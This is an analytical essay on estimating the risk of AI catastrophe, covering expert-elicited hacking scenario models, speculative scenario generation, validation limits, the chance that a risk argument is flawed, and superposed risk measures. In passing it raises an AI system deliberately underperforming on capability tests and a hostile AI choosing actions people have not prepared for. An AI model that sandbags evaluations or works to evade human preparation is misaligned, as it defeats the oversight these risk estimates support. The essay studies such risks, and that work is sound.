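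Each run is in effect a model, with expected annual loss as the inner measure. The experts' ranges determine the model weights, and the output is a spread of inner figures across models, to which an outer measure can be applied. Murray and colleagues give the example of being 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion if an AI system scores above a certain level. The $1 billion figure is a quantile of the spread, as superposed VaR is, but at the low end. A cautious regulator would want the high-end figure, which expected damage has only a 10% chance of exceeding.

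The inner measure is also mild. The runs vary the factors but not the random outcomes, so they show the average yearly loss under each set of assumptions, not the loss in a terrible year. The team accepts that this probably understates the risk when a few huge losses dominate the total, and recommends modelling such losses separately.

### What the hacking scenarios found

With AI at the level of October 2025, expected annual losses were above the no-AI baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Phishing by amateurs had the largest proportional increase. Losses were significantly higher still with an AI system that could solve every task in both test sets. The "current" setting in these results is now more than a year old, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then.

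In the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The source of the estimates helps explain why. The team approached 43 security specialists, and nine agreed to take part. One scenario required 50 estimates from each of them in every round, so they covered only ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team used simulated experts, created by prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI system made by Anthropic, to answer as five different security specialists.

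These simulated experts often reasoned that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Where the baseline included a small chance of very large values, these ranges lowered the average even if the experts thought AI made no difference. The apparent fall in risk is therefore partly an artefact of the method.

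In the one scenario that both kinds of expert assessed, their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average. But the simulated experts gave values up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage. Because these values are multiplied together, the two groups' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues conclude that the simulated experts' estimates may be systematically too low.

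One human expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's average, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some outliers were about as confident as anyone else. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

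The model's structure has other weaknesses. Engineers normally add a "leak" term to such models to cover routes to failure they have not listed, but the team set it to zero for simplicity. The team also ignored most links between factors, although an attack that became easier would presumably attract more attackers. Jackson and colleagues point out that ten factors have 45 possible pairwise links, and most current models assume that none exist.

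If testers fail to bring out an AI system's full ability, or if the system deliberately underperforms, the estimates in every scenario will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other uncertainty in the model if it were included. Comparing scenarios or experts would not reveal the error, because they all start from the same test results.

The team measures economic damage in dollars per year in all nine scenarios, and even the attacks on infrastructure would fall far short of ending civilisation. The team believes the method would also suit biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI, but has tested it in depth only on hacking. For loss of control, a world without AI cannot serve as a baseline.

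### Dark speculation

A scenario model covers only the scenarios that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a routine for adding more. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. The routine is meant to move events from the third group to the second before they happen.

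Their precedent is an American terrorism insurance programme in which insurers estimate their losses from attacks that have never occurred. One scenario is a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta, with the street corner and wind direction specified. For AI, one team would write similarly detailed stories. A separate group of insurance underwriters would then estimate how often each event might happen and what it would cost. The organisers would add the results to a running total, publish it and commission another story.

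If λ is the number of events expected per year and ξ the average loss from each, the total is

expected annual loss = λ_O ξ_O + λ_I ξ_I

where O stands for observed events and I for imagined ones. The unimagined events have no term.

The formula also gives the average error from not speculating. Suppose an imagined event would happen once in 200 years and cost $100 billion, adding $500 million a year to the expected loss. If an analyst without the programme had a 20% chance (π) of thinking of the event anyway, they would understate the expected annual loss by an average of (1 − π)λξ, or $400 million.

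This benefit depends on the underwriters being right on average. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates but assume that these cancel out, though they concede that the estimates can't be checked against reality until a catastrophe occurs. If the underwriters put the event's frequency ten times too high, they would overstate the annual loss by $4.5 billion, a far larger error than leaving the event out. Carpenter and colleagues discuss this danger and hope that separating storytellers from underwriters will reduce it, since an underwriter has less reason to believe a vivid story.

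The terrorism programme gives only partial support for the idea, because the information it collects from insurers is mainly about losses. Frequency is harder to estimate. The chance of a bomb at a given street corner on a given morning is practically zero, so underwriters would have to estimate the frequency of a class of similar events. The classes must not overlap, or the total will include some risks twice.

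Speculation can identify a loss that was missing from all existing models, which reweighting those models cannot do. It could also make analysts overconfident if they mistook a long list for a complete one. Carpenter and colleagues add that a hostile AI system might favour actions that people had not prepared for. They have not yet tried the process, but argue that running it is the best way to find out whether it is useless.

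### Why no record of outcomes tests these estimates

Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no outcomes for backtesting. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, note that nobody can validate a risk model without observing the outcomes it is meant to help prevent. Near misses might serve as a substitute, but records of them are poor.

Years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence against the concerned group's estimate. Suppose the concerned group and the sceptics start with equal weights in 2023, and each group's probability is spread over the years to 2100 as a constant annual risk. Three years without a catastrophe would lower the concerned group's weight from 50% to 49.8%. If none had happened by 2050, it would still be 48%. If most of the danger comes later, when AI systems are more capable, the early years are even weaker evidence.

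The technology also changes too fast for old results to stay relevant. A year without a catastrophe is evidence about the AI systems in use that year, but later systems may have new abilities. Even if damage from hacking rose, it would be hard to attribute the rise to a particular level of AI ability, because attackers and defenders would also have been changing their methods.

Human extinction poses a further difficulty because nobody would be alive to record it. Every analyst who looks back will find no extinctions, whether the annual chance was one in a million or one in ten. Philosophers disagree about how much, if anything, we can learn about that chance from having survived. The difficulty largely disappears for disasters that would leave most people alive.

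### What can be tested

Researchers can test some of the steps individually. An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without help from AI. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 RAND exercise in which teams of researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack. Access to AI made little appreciable difference to how well they did. The result covers only the planning stage and AI systems that are now long out of date. Results from any other trial will also become outdated, because they apply only to the systems used and new trials are expensive to run.

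Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions of how much AI will help people in hacking trials before the trials take place. Comparing these predictions with the results would be a much stronger test than asking whether the estimates look reasonable, because a trial could prove them wrong. It would also test the link between test scores and real tasks, on which the whole method depends.

Incident data can test predictions about real-world attacks. One of the scenario models predicts that once AI can solve all the BountyBench tasks, the average attacker will launch substantially more ransomware attacks that both lock and steal data. The team thinks the rise should be large enough for security companies to notice. If AI reached that level and no rise followed, that would be evidence against the model.

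But the data have serious gaps. Attackers reveal little about their failures, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Estimates of the damage from the same kind of attack vary widely between sources. Vulnerability databases typically do not record whether AI played a part. As attackers adopt AI for ordinary work, there will also be fewer attacks without AI to compare against.

An absence of incidents can still put an upper limit on their estimated probability. If there had been no attack of a certain kind in 30 years, an annual chance above about 9.5% would be hard to defend, since it would give less than a 5% chance of going that long without one. But that limit applies to the past 30 years, and the worry is that AI will make such attacks easier.

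Some forecasts about AI can already be checked. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a September 2025 follow-up to the 2022 tournament. It found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to AI test results that later occurred, and that the specialists had also badly underestimated progress. This is a reason to put less weight on both groups' views of how fast AI will improve, but it is weaker evidence about catastrophe. A sceptic whose low estimate depended on slow progress should raise it, but one who expected society to cope with powerful AI could reasonably leave it unchanged. Since the groups in the 2023 study disagreed mainly about the long term, forecasts for the next few years may do little to show which is right.

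The 2026 workshop proposed **partial validation**, which means checking separate parts of a risk model when nobody can check the whole. For instance, data from an uplift trial could be compared with the model's estimate for the same step. This should happen before anyone uses the data to update the model, because an estimate that already reflects the data can't be tested against them. Jackson and colleagues think research on how to design such trials has been neglected.

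Jackson and colleagues also suggest two checks that don't require data on outcomes, though they acknowledge that neither can show that the model is true. If large changes to one input barely affect the result, an error in that input matters less. If different groups of experts produce the same ranking of which factors matter most, the model is at least internally coherent. A model that omitted the most likely route to catastrophe could still pass both checks.

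Jackson and colleagues also recommend comparing several models and treating agreement between them as a reason for confidence. As with banks' models, agreement is a reason for confidence only if the models are independent. They cite weather forecasting, where combining models and weighting each by its past accuracy gives better-calibrated forecasts. Weather forecasters can score their models every day, but for AI catastrophe the weights would have to come from accuracy on other questions or from somebody's judgement. Jackson and colleagues also suggest, more modestly and perhaps more usefully, that models that disagree about the size of a risk can still agree about which precaution would reduce it most.

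### From a tested step to an untested whole

The estimated probability of a route to catastrophe is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and a test of one step improves only one of them. Suppose a route has five steps, and the probability of each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, the probability of the whole route is uncertain by a factor of about 12. A perfect test of one step would reduce this only to a factor of 9.

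Tests are more informative when they show that a necessary step is very difficult. The chance that an attempt succeeds is the product of the chances of completing each step once it is reached, so it cannot be larger than any of them. If attackers who reach a certain step complete it at most 1% of the time, an attempt by that route has at most a 1% chance of success, however easy the other steps are. A trial in which everyone completes the step does not set such a limit.

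Both kinds of result can mislead if the steps are linked. For example, if one attacker in ten is skilled and always completes both steps of a two-step attack, while the others always fail at both, separate trials of each step would correctly find a success rate of 10%. Multiplying the two rates gives 1%, but the attack's true success rate is 10%. To avoid this error, a trial of the second step would have to use only people who had completed the first. Murray and colleagues ask their experts for conditional probabilities of this kind, but separate trials of each step will not test them.

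Researchers can also test the early steps of each route much more easily than the late ones. They can ask volunteers to plan an attack or break into a practice network, but they cannot release a pathogen to see how far it spreads or let an AI system try to take over a country. Evidence therefore tends to accumulate for the early steps, while estimates for the final steps still depend on judgement.

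Routes that nobody has listed are out of reach of any trial. If there are several possible routes, then

P(catastrophe) ≤ P(route 1) + P(route 2) + … + P(an unlisted route)

Jackson and colleagues note that many current methods may give lower bounds on risk, because they cover only some of the routes to catastrophe. That is true only if the methods don't overestimate the risk from the routes they do cover. Suppose the listed routes added up to 0.1%, with no overlap, and the chance of catastrophe by an unlisted route was between 0 and 5%. Even if researchers had tested every listed step perfectly, the total could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5.1%.

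## The chance that the argument behind an estimate is wrong

An unlisted route to catastrophe is only one way for the argument behind an estimate to fail. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that allows for any failure, including a false assumption or a slip in the arithmetic. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens, A that the argument is sound and ¬A that it is not. Then

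P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

A risk report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe (X) if the report's argument is sound (A). Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is also one in a thousand. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds one in a million to the total probability of catastrophe, which is a thousand times the report's figure.

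The formula is a mixture distribution with two models, whose weights are P(A) and P(¬A). It can raise or lower an estimate, as two invented cases show:

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound | 0.1% | 50% |
| Chance that the argument is sound | 90% | 70% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it is unsound | 10% | 5% |
| First term | 0.09% | 35% |
| Second term | 1% | 1.5% |
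| Overall chance of catastrophe | 1.09% | 36.5% |

In the first case, over nine tenths of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. In the second, the same kind of doubt lowers the estimate by more than a quarter. The size of the correction is

P(X) − P(X | A) = P(¬A) × [P(X | ¬A) − P(X | A)]

so its direction depends on whether catastrophe is more likely without the argument than with it. Ord and colleagues concentrate on extremely low estimates, where almost any value of P(X | ¬A) will be higher, and note that the effect reverses for extremely high ones.

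In 2023, the concerned group estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 20%, and the sceptics estimated it at 0.12%. If each group's reasoning has a 5% chance of being unsound, and the risk would then be 2%, the sceptics' figure rises to 0.21%, while the concerned group's falls only slightly, to 19.1%. But a forecaster may have allowed for such errors already, in which case applying the formula to their estimate would count the same doubt twice.

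### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. They find the usual division between parameter and model uncertainty too crude because it omits calculation errors and failures of the background theory. To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer takes a theory of gravity, builds a model from the positions and speeds of the relevant bodies, and calculates a probability from the model. The theory and model need only be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for most asteroids but not for electrons in an atom.

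With T for an adequate theory, M for an adequate model and C for a correct calculation,

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

The last factor is independent of the others because an arithmetic error is equally likely whether the model is good or bad. If the three factors are 99%, 95% and 98%, the argument has a 92% chance of being sound.

Theories, models and calculations have all failed in serious work. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay also produces heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric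 ones.

In arguments about AI, some of the three parts are much more doubtful than others. Anyone can check the multiplication in Carlsmith's six-step argument, so nearly all the doubt concerns whether those are the right six steps and whether the ideas behind them apply to future AI systems.

### How often arguments fail

No one has measured how often risk assessments contain a serious error, so Ord and colleagues use evidence from other fields. In a large database of biomedical papers, journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Studies of hospitals found dosing errors in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though such errors can kill. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results were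 flawed, largely because of rounding and copying errors.

These rates measure different things, and none directly estimates P(¬A). A rounding error may leave a paper's conclusion intact, and many papers with fatal flaws are never retracted. Still, the evidence makes it hard to believe that a long argument has less than a one in a million chance of failing. Ord and colleagues consider one mistake per thousand simple calculations a reasonable estimate, and they treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws.

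### The collider case

Their main example is the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up in the United States, physicists studied whether it could create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space without destroying the stars, and from this the physicists put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

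The argument takes about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, over a million times the stated risk. It did contain a flaw, because it did not allow for only survivors being able to look back at the record. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected analysis put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, so in this case the flaw in the argument did not mean that the collider was dangerous.

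For the newer Large Hadron Collider, the worry was black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists had published no probability for such a disaster, although Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main safety analysis, put it at less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. If the probability is that small, the first term of the formula is negligible, and practically all the risk comes from the chance that the physics is wrong.

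Ord and colleagues calculated how low the risk from a flawed safety argument would have to be for the experiment to be acceptable. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths in a world of 6.5 billion people, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw, P(¬A) × P(X | ¬A), has to be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to assume it was that low without further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

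"Probing the Improbable" praises the Large Hadron Collider safety report for using three arguments in sequence. The first is that black holes should evaporate at once. If they do not, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. If that is wrong too, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. The later arguments matter only if the earlier ones fail, so each reduces the unanalysed part of the risk.

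### Where the missing probability could come from

It is unclear where a value for P(X | ¬A) would come from. An argument can be unsound for reasons ranging from a misplaced decimal point to an unknown law of physics, and each would imply a different risk. In the low case above, the overall risk ranges from 0.09% to 10.09% as P(X | ¬A) goes from 0 to 100%. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what value to use.

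Their reply is to work backwards, as they did for the collider. A decision-maker may only need to know whether P(X | ¬A) is above or below the level at which the decision would change. This helps when that level is very high or very low. If a 1% risk would be acceptable in the low case and a 2% risk would not, the decision-maker has to know P(X | ¬A) to within about ten percentage points, and working backwards doesn't provide that precision.

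*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough numbers are normal in risk management. The engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger* also lacked large statistical trials, and people have to use imprecise and contested expert judgements when doing nothing is itself a choice. This is a good reason to make a rough estimate of P(X | ¬A), but it doesn't favour 10% over 1%.

If the argument behind an estimate is wrong, a sensible starting point is the probability one would have given before hearing it. Someone who rejects Carlsmith's reasoning could rely instead on other arguments about AI, or on the record of earlier technologies. Those could also be wrong, but if the arguments are independent, the chance that all of them fail shrinks with each one added. Two independent arguments that each have a 10% chance of failing have a 1% chance of both failing.

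Another objection is that the formula would make even trivial acts look dangerous, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and that the two risks therefore cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper. If there were a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion is right, the overall risk would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

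### Spreading out the steps of one argument

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's entry in an essay contest, uses a single argument, adapted from Carlsmith's, and examines how uncertain its probabilities are. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each of six steps from the invention of human-level AI to a catastrophe caused by an out-of-control system. A program then picked one answer at random for each step, usually from different people, and multiplied the six together. It did this 5,000 times.

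The method comes from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. An equation that multiplies several best guesses can predict many civilisations on average, even when there is a good chance of none, because one of the factors may be close to zero. Bates saw the same pattern in AI risk. A single answer of 2% keeps the product at or below 2%, because no other answer can exceed 100%.

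Just over half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about one in twenty gave 50% or more. Bates's headline estimate was 1.6%, but the same survey gives very different figures depending on how one combines the answers:

| Method | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
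| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the geometric mean | 2.3% |
| Mix answers from different people, then take the arithmetic mean | 9.7% |
| Mix answers from different people, then take the geometric mean | 1.6% |

The geometric mean of two probabilities here is the square root of the product of their odds, p/(1 − p), converted back to a probability. For 0.01% and 10%, it is 0.33%, while the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 5%.

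If these two figures come from rival models with equal weights, the mixture gives a 5% chance of catastrophe, so $5 is the fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens. The geometric mean is closer to a typical opinion. It can be a good way to pool forecasts from people who look at the same evidence, because it is sensitive to the difference between 1% and 0.01%, which barely affects an arithmetic mean. But it is too low as the probability implied by Bates's simulations. If one simulation in twenty has a risk of at least 50%, those simulations alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the average, which is already more than the geometric mean of 1.6%.

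Mixing answers from different people also lowers the result. Suppose one person gives 90% for each of six steps and another gives 30%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 53% and 0.07%, which average 27%. If the program mixes their answers at random, the average is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. Mixing makes sense if people's errors at different steps are unrelated, but less so if the first person is pessimistic about every step for the same reason. Bates accepts that the method is fragile when steps are correlated.

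A few extreme answers also have a large effect. When Bates removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers for each step, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

A more basic objection is that all 5,000 simulations have the same structure. In each, catastrophe happens only if six things go wrong in turn, and any other route to it has a probability of zero. If each of the six steps has a 60% chance, the chance of catastrophe is 4.7%. If instead humanity survives only when six things go right, each with a 60% chance, the chance of catastrophe is 95%. The spread in the answers to Bates's questions cannot show which structure is closer to the truth.

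Bates acknowledges that the results hold only under specific structural assumptions, and later tried changing one. The estimate fell from 9.8% to 6.7% when the model included the possibility that researchers find a way to control AI before a catastrophe. Adding routes that bypass some of the six steps would raise it.

The spread of answers also doesn't show that the world is probably safe. Someone who answers 50% may think that the outcome depends on luck, or may be unsure whether the problem is very easy or very hard. The difference matters because research could settle how hard the problem is, but not an outcome that depends on luck.

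### How learning from limited data fattens the tail

Bates spread out the probability of an event that either happens or does not. When losses can vary in size, doubt about the model also changes the probability of the largest losses. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed how strong this effect can be.

Suppose the growth of consumption follows a normal distribution with a known mean and an unknown standard deviation s. An analyst has n observations and a prior for s proportional to 1/sᵏ. Averaging over all the values of s that remain possible turns the normal distribution into a Student's t, whose density far from the centre falls only like a power of the distance:

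f(y) ∝ [1 + (y − μ)² / (nv)]^(−(n+k)/2)

Here y is a possible growth figure, μ is the mean and v is the variance in the sample. (The formula implies n + k − 1 degrees of freedom, not the n + k that Weitzman states.)

With k = 1, the chance of a fall of more than five estimated standard deviations below the mean would be about one in 3.5 million if the estimate were exactly right, about one in 800,000 if it came from a hundred observations, and about one in 3,700 if it came from ten. Relatively few observations are enough to estimate the middle of the distribution well, but they include few or no extreme events, so the tail still depends heavily on the prior.

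Weitzman combined this with a standard assumption about poverty, that an extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. Write C for future consumption as a share of today's. The value of an extra dollar is proportional to C^(−η), where η measures risk aversion. With η = 2, halving consumption makes the dollar worth four times as much. If s is known and growth is the logarithm of C, the average value is finite:

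E[C^(−η)] = exp(−ημ + η²s²/2)

If s is unknown, the analyst has to average this expression over s. The expression grows exponentially in s², while the probability of a large s shrinks only as an inverse power of s, so the average is infinite. More data make that probability shrink faster, but the average remains infinite for any finite number of observations.

Weitzman keeps the average value of an extra dollar finite by putting a floor under consumption, below which civilisation would not survive. He ties the floor to how much society would pay to avoid that outcome. Under the dismal theorem, the average value grows without limit as the floor approaches zero. With η = 2, a dollar at the floor is worth 10,000 times as much as a dollar today if the floor is 1% of today's consumption, and a million times as much if it is 0.1%. If the average would otherwise be 1, a one in a million chance of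 reaching the floor raises it by 1% in the first case and doubles it in the second.

The result needs three conditions besides limited data:

- The prior must not rule out large values of s too firmly. A finite average requires a prior that falls faster than any power of 1/s. One that excludes every value of s above some limit would do, though the average could still be very large.
- Risk aversion must stay above some positive level even as consumption approaches zero.
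- Nothing known in advance can limit the total damage. A loss confined to a small part of society's wealth does not qualify.

Weitzman suggests that decision theory may not need to add ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones, because ordinary risk aversion already makes an unknown spread much worse than a known one. His theorem does not apply to a bare probability of AI catastrophe, which has no spread parameter, but it could matter for estimates of how large the damage might be.

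### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that these conditions do not hold for a wide range of uncertain situations. He developed the criticism in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), arguing in part that a fat tail alone does not make expected utility infinite. If the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to c^q, expected utility is finite whenever q + 2 − η is positive. It is finite for η = 2.5 and q = 1.5, but not for η = 3.5 and q = 1. In the draft, Nordhaus also calls the expected value of an extra dollar finite in the first case, but that requires q + 1 − η to be positive, and it is zero.

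This example has a fat tail in the level of consumption, whereas Weitzman's is in the logarithm of consumption, as Nordhaus acknowledges. The difference favours Weitzman's result, because a fat tail in the logarithm makes a fall to almost nothing far more likely. The average value of an extra dollar is then infinite for any positive η.

The objection to the utility function is stronger. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of a collision. People do not behave this way, and Nordhaus prefers to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad. The theorem also does not model policy. If the worst asteroids were impossible to stop, they could account for most of the expected loss without affecting how much anyone should spend on deflection.

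Nordhaus then looked for evidence that the tail is fat enough. Data on the ancient climate seemed to put an upper limit on how strongly temperature responds to greenhouse gases, and the distribution of past collapses in consumption did not have a fat enough tail. Neither finding rules out a fat enough tail for an unprecedented disaster, because a limit on temperature does not necessarily limit damage, and economic history includes only collapses that some society survived to record.

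Nordhaus still concluded that some tail events are extremely important, and Weitzman (2011) said he was more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. Much of the remaining disagreement is about the limit on losses. Any limit removes the infinity, but Weitzman had already warned that the answer could then depend mainly on where the analyst set it, which is the part of the model with the least evidence behind it.

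## The formulas and axioms applied to a single AI catastrophe

Weitzman and Nordhaus disagreed about the size of the worst loss. For a single AI catastrophe, that size can be left unspecified and written as L, so that models differ only in the probability of the catastrophe. Each model is then one number, so this should be the simplest case for a superposed risk measure.

Three searches of preprints and one of the wider web found no published application of a superposed risk measure to AI catastrophe. Four searches are too few to rule one out, but they did find some closely related work.

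The closest work is *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Lohn starts with two groups of forecasters, one that puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001 and one that puts it at 0.25. He replaces each probability with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. An estimate of 0.25 could therefore stand for [0.25, 0.75, 0], which contains no ignorance, or for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which is almost entirely ignorance. Lohn reports the ignorance separately and does not convert it into a charge.

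Other work uses one half of the method or the other. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes VaR and ES for companies that put AI into a supply chain, with loss distributions borrowed from similar technologies. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets out rival scenarios for the probability of extinction and asks what a planner would pay to bring it down to zero. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, come closest to a test of the axioms. They work at the Federal Reserve, though the views are their own, and they ask which properties of a coherent risk measure still hold for harm done by AI agents at work in firms, such as mistaken payments and leaked data. (The phrase "AI model risk" is a poor guide to this literature. In *Belief at Risk* (2026), for example, it means errors made by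 an AI agent, not errors in estimates of the danger from AI.)

### Two models and one loss

Lohn's two figures can serve as two models, each with a weight of one half. The catastrophe has a probability of 0.001 under the sceptical model and 0.25 under the concerned model. The loss is L if it happens and zero otherwise. The calculations from here on are illustrations, not published estimates.

| | Inner measure: expected loss | Inner measure: ES over the worst 1% |
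|---|---|---|
| Sceptical model | 0.001L | 0.1L |
| Concerned model | 0.25L | L |
| Average of the two | 0.1255L | 0.55L |
| Worst case | 0.25L | L |
| Range | 0.249L | 0.9L |
| Mixture distribution | 0.1255L | L |

In the expected-loss column, the average and the mixture are the same. If p_m is the probability under model m, then

∫ p_m L dμ(m) = L × ∫ p_m dμ(m)

and only the mean probability matters. Two forecasters who both said 12.55% would produce the same 0.1255L as these two, who differ by a factor of 250. The second layer of the superposed measure has disappeared.

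It is easy to leave out disagreement between estimates by accident. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring and regulating AI systems, defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm. If a regulator adopted that definition and averaged several teams' estimates, the result would not depend on how far the teams disagreed. That is the right result for someone who cares only about expected loss, but if the disagreement is meant to count, at least one of the two layers has to use something other than an average.

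### Why averaging can lower the charge

Making the inner measure stricter means the second layer affects the result again, but it lowers the estimated risk compared with merging the models. With ES over the worst 1% of cases, the average across models is 0.55L, while the mixture gives L. A bank that averaged the models' separate results would hold little more than half as much capital as one that merged the models first.

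For a single event of fixed size, the formula for ES over the worst 1% is

ES = L × min(p / 0.01, 1)

Under the sceptical model, the catastrophe has a probability of 0.1%, so it fills a tenth of the worst 1% of cases and ES is a tenth of L. Under the concerned model, its probability is 25%, so it fills the worst 1% completely and ES is L. The other 24 percentage points have no effect because ES cannot exceed L. In an equal mixture of the two models, however, part of that excess probability fills the space that the sceptical model leaves empty. The catastrophe's mean probability is 12.55%, well above the 1% needed for ES to equal L.

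The general result is in Fadina, Liu and Wang (2021), *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty*: for a given loss, ES is concave in the probability model. The proof is short if one writes ES as a minimum,

ES_α(X) = min over η of { η + E[max(X − η, 0)] / α }

where X is the loss. For any fixed η, the expression in braces is a straight line in the probabilities, and the minimum of a collection of straight lines can only bend downwards. Here the graph of ES against p rises steadily to L at p = 1% and is flat from there on. The average of two points on either side of the bend lies below the graph. If both models are on the same side, there is no discount. Probabilities of 0.1% and 0.5%, for example, give 0.3L whether one averages or mixes.

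The discount can be much larger than in the table. If the concerned model's weight is only 3.6%, the mean probability is 1%. The requirement under the mixture is still the full L, but the average falls to 0.13L.

With VaR, the average across models can be below or above the mixture's value. VaR at the 1% level is zero if the probability of catastrophe is at most 1%, and L if it is higher. The two models' average of 0.5L is again below the mixture's L. But if the models' probabilities had been zero and 1.5%, the average would still have been 0.5L, while the mixture's VaR would have been zero.

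Fadina and colleagues discuss what they call uncertainty aversion, which requires that adding a model to the set never lower the risk figure. The average ES lacks this property. The concerned model alone gives a figure of L, and adding a sceptical model with equal weight cuts it to 0.55L. They point out that a risk manager may want this, because a new model under which the loss looks safe is some reason to relax. But they also prove that the worst case is the only uncertainty-averse measure that returns a sure loss unchanged and never rates one position as riskier than another when it is no riskier under any model.

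### When the weights are unequal

Now let the concerned model have a weight of 0.1 and the sceptical model 0.9, with expected loss as the inner measure. Applying VaR and ES across the models gives:

| Confidence level of the outer measure | Outer VaR | Outer ES |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.001L | 0.051L |
| 80% | 0.001L | 0.1255L |
| 90% | 0.001L | 0.25L |
| 95% | 0.25L | 0.25L |

The outer VaR depends only on the sceptical model up to a confidence level of 90%, and only on the concerned model above it. With just two models, it has no intermediate values. It jumps just as abruptly if the level stays at 90% and the weight on the concerned model changes, from 0.001L at a weight of 9% to 0.25L at 11%. Arguments about the future of AI are very unlikely to be precise enough to choose between those two weights.

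Outer ES instead rises smoothly with the confidence level and reaches the worst case at 90%. This is a strong practical reason to prefer it when the set has only a few models.

Banks rarely face the problem in this form, since their model sets usually contain thousands of parameter values and the inner figures are spread over a continuous range. But opinion about AI may be split in two. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes some experts as seeing AI as a controllable tool and others as seeing it as an uncontrollable agent.

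### The same measure in probability units

All these figures depend on L, whose value is unknown. If L is infinite, as some people assume the loss from extinction is, then 0.001L and 0.25L are both infinite and the range between them is undefined. Dividing by L removes this difficulty. The inner figure under each model is then the probability p_m, and the superposed measure S = ζ(p) is also a probability.

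A probability cannot be held as capital, but it can be compared with a limit. Suppose a regulator will allow a project only if the chance of catastrophe is at most t. With a benchmark estimate p⁰ and model risk MR = S − p⁰, the rule S ≤ t becomes

p⁰ ≤ t − MR

so the benchmark has to clear the threshold by a margin that depends on how much the models disagree. If the threshold were 1%, the sceptical model the benchmark and the weights equal, then an outer average would give a margin of 12.45 percentage points. This is more than the threshold itself, so the project fails.

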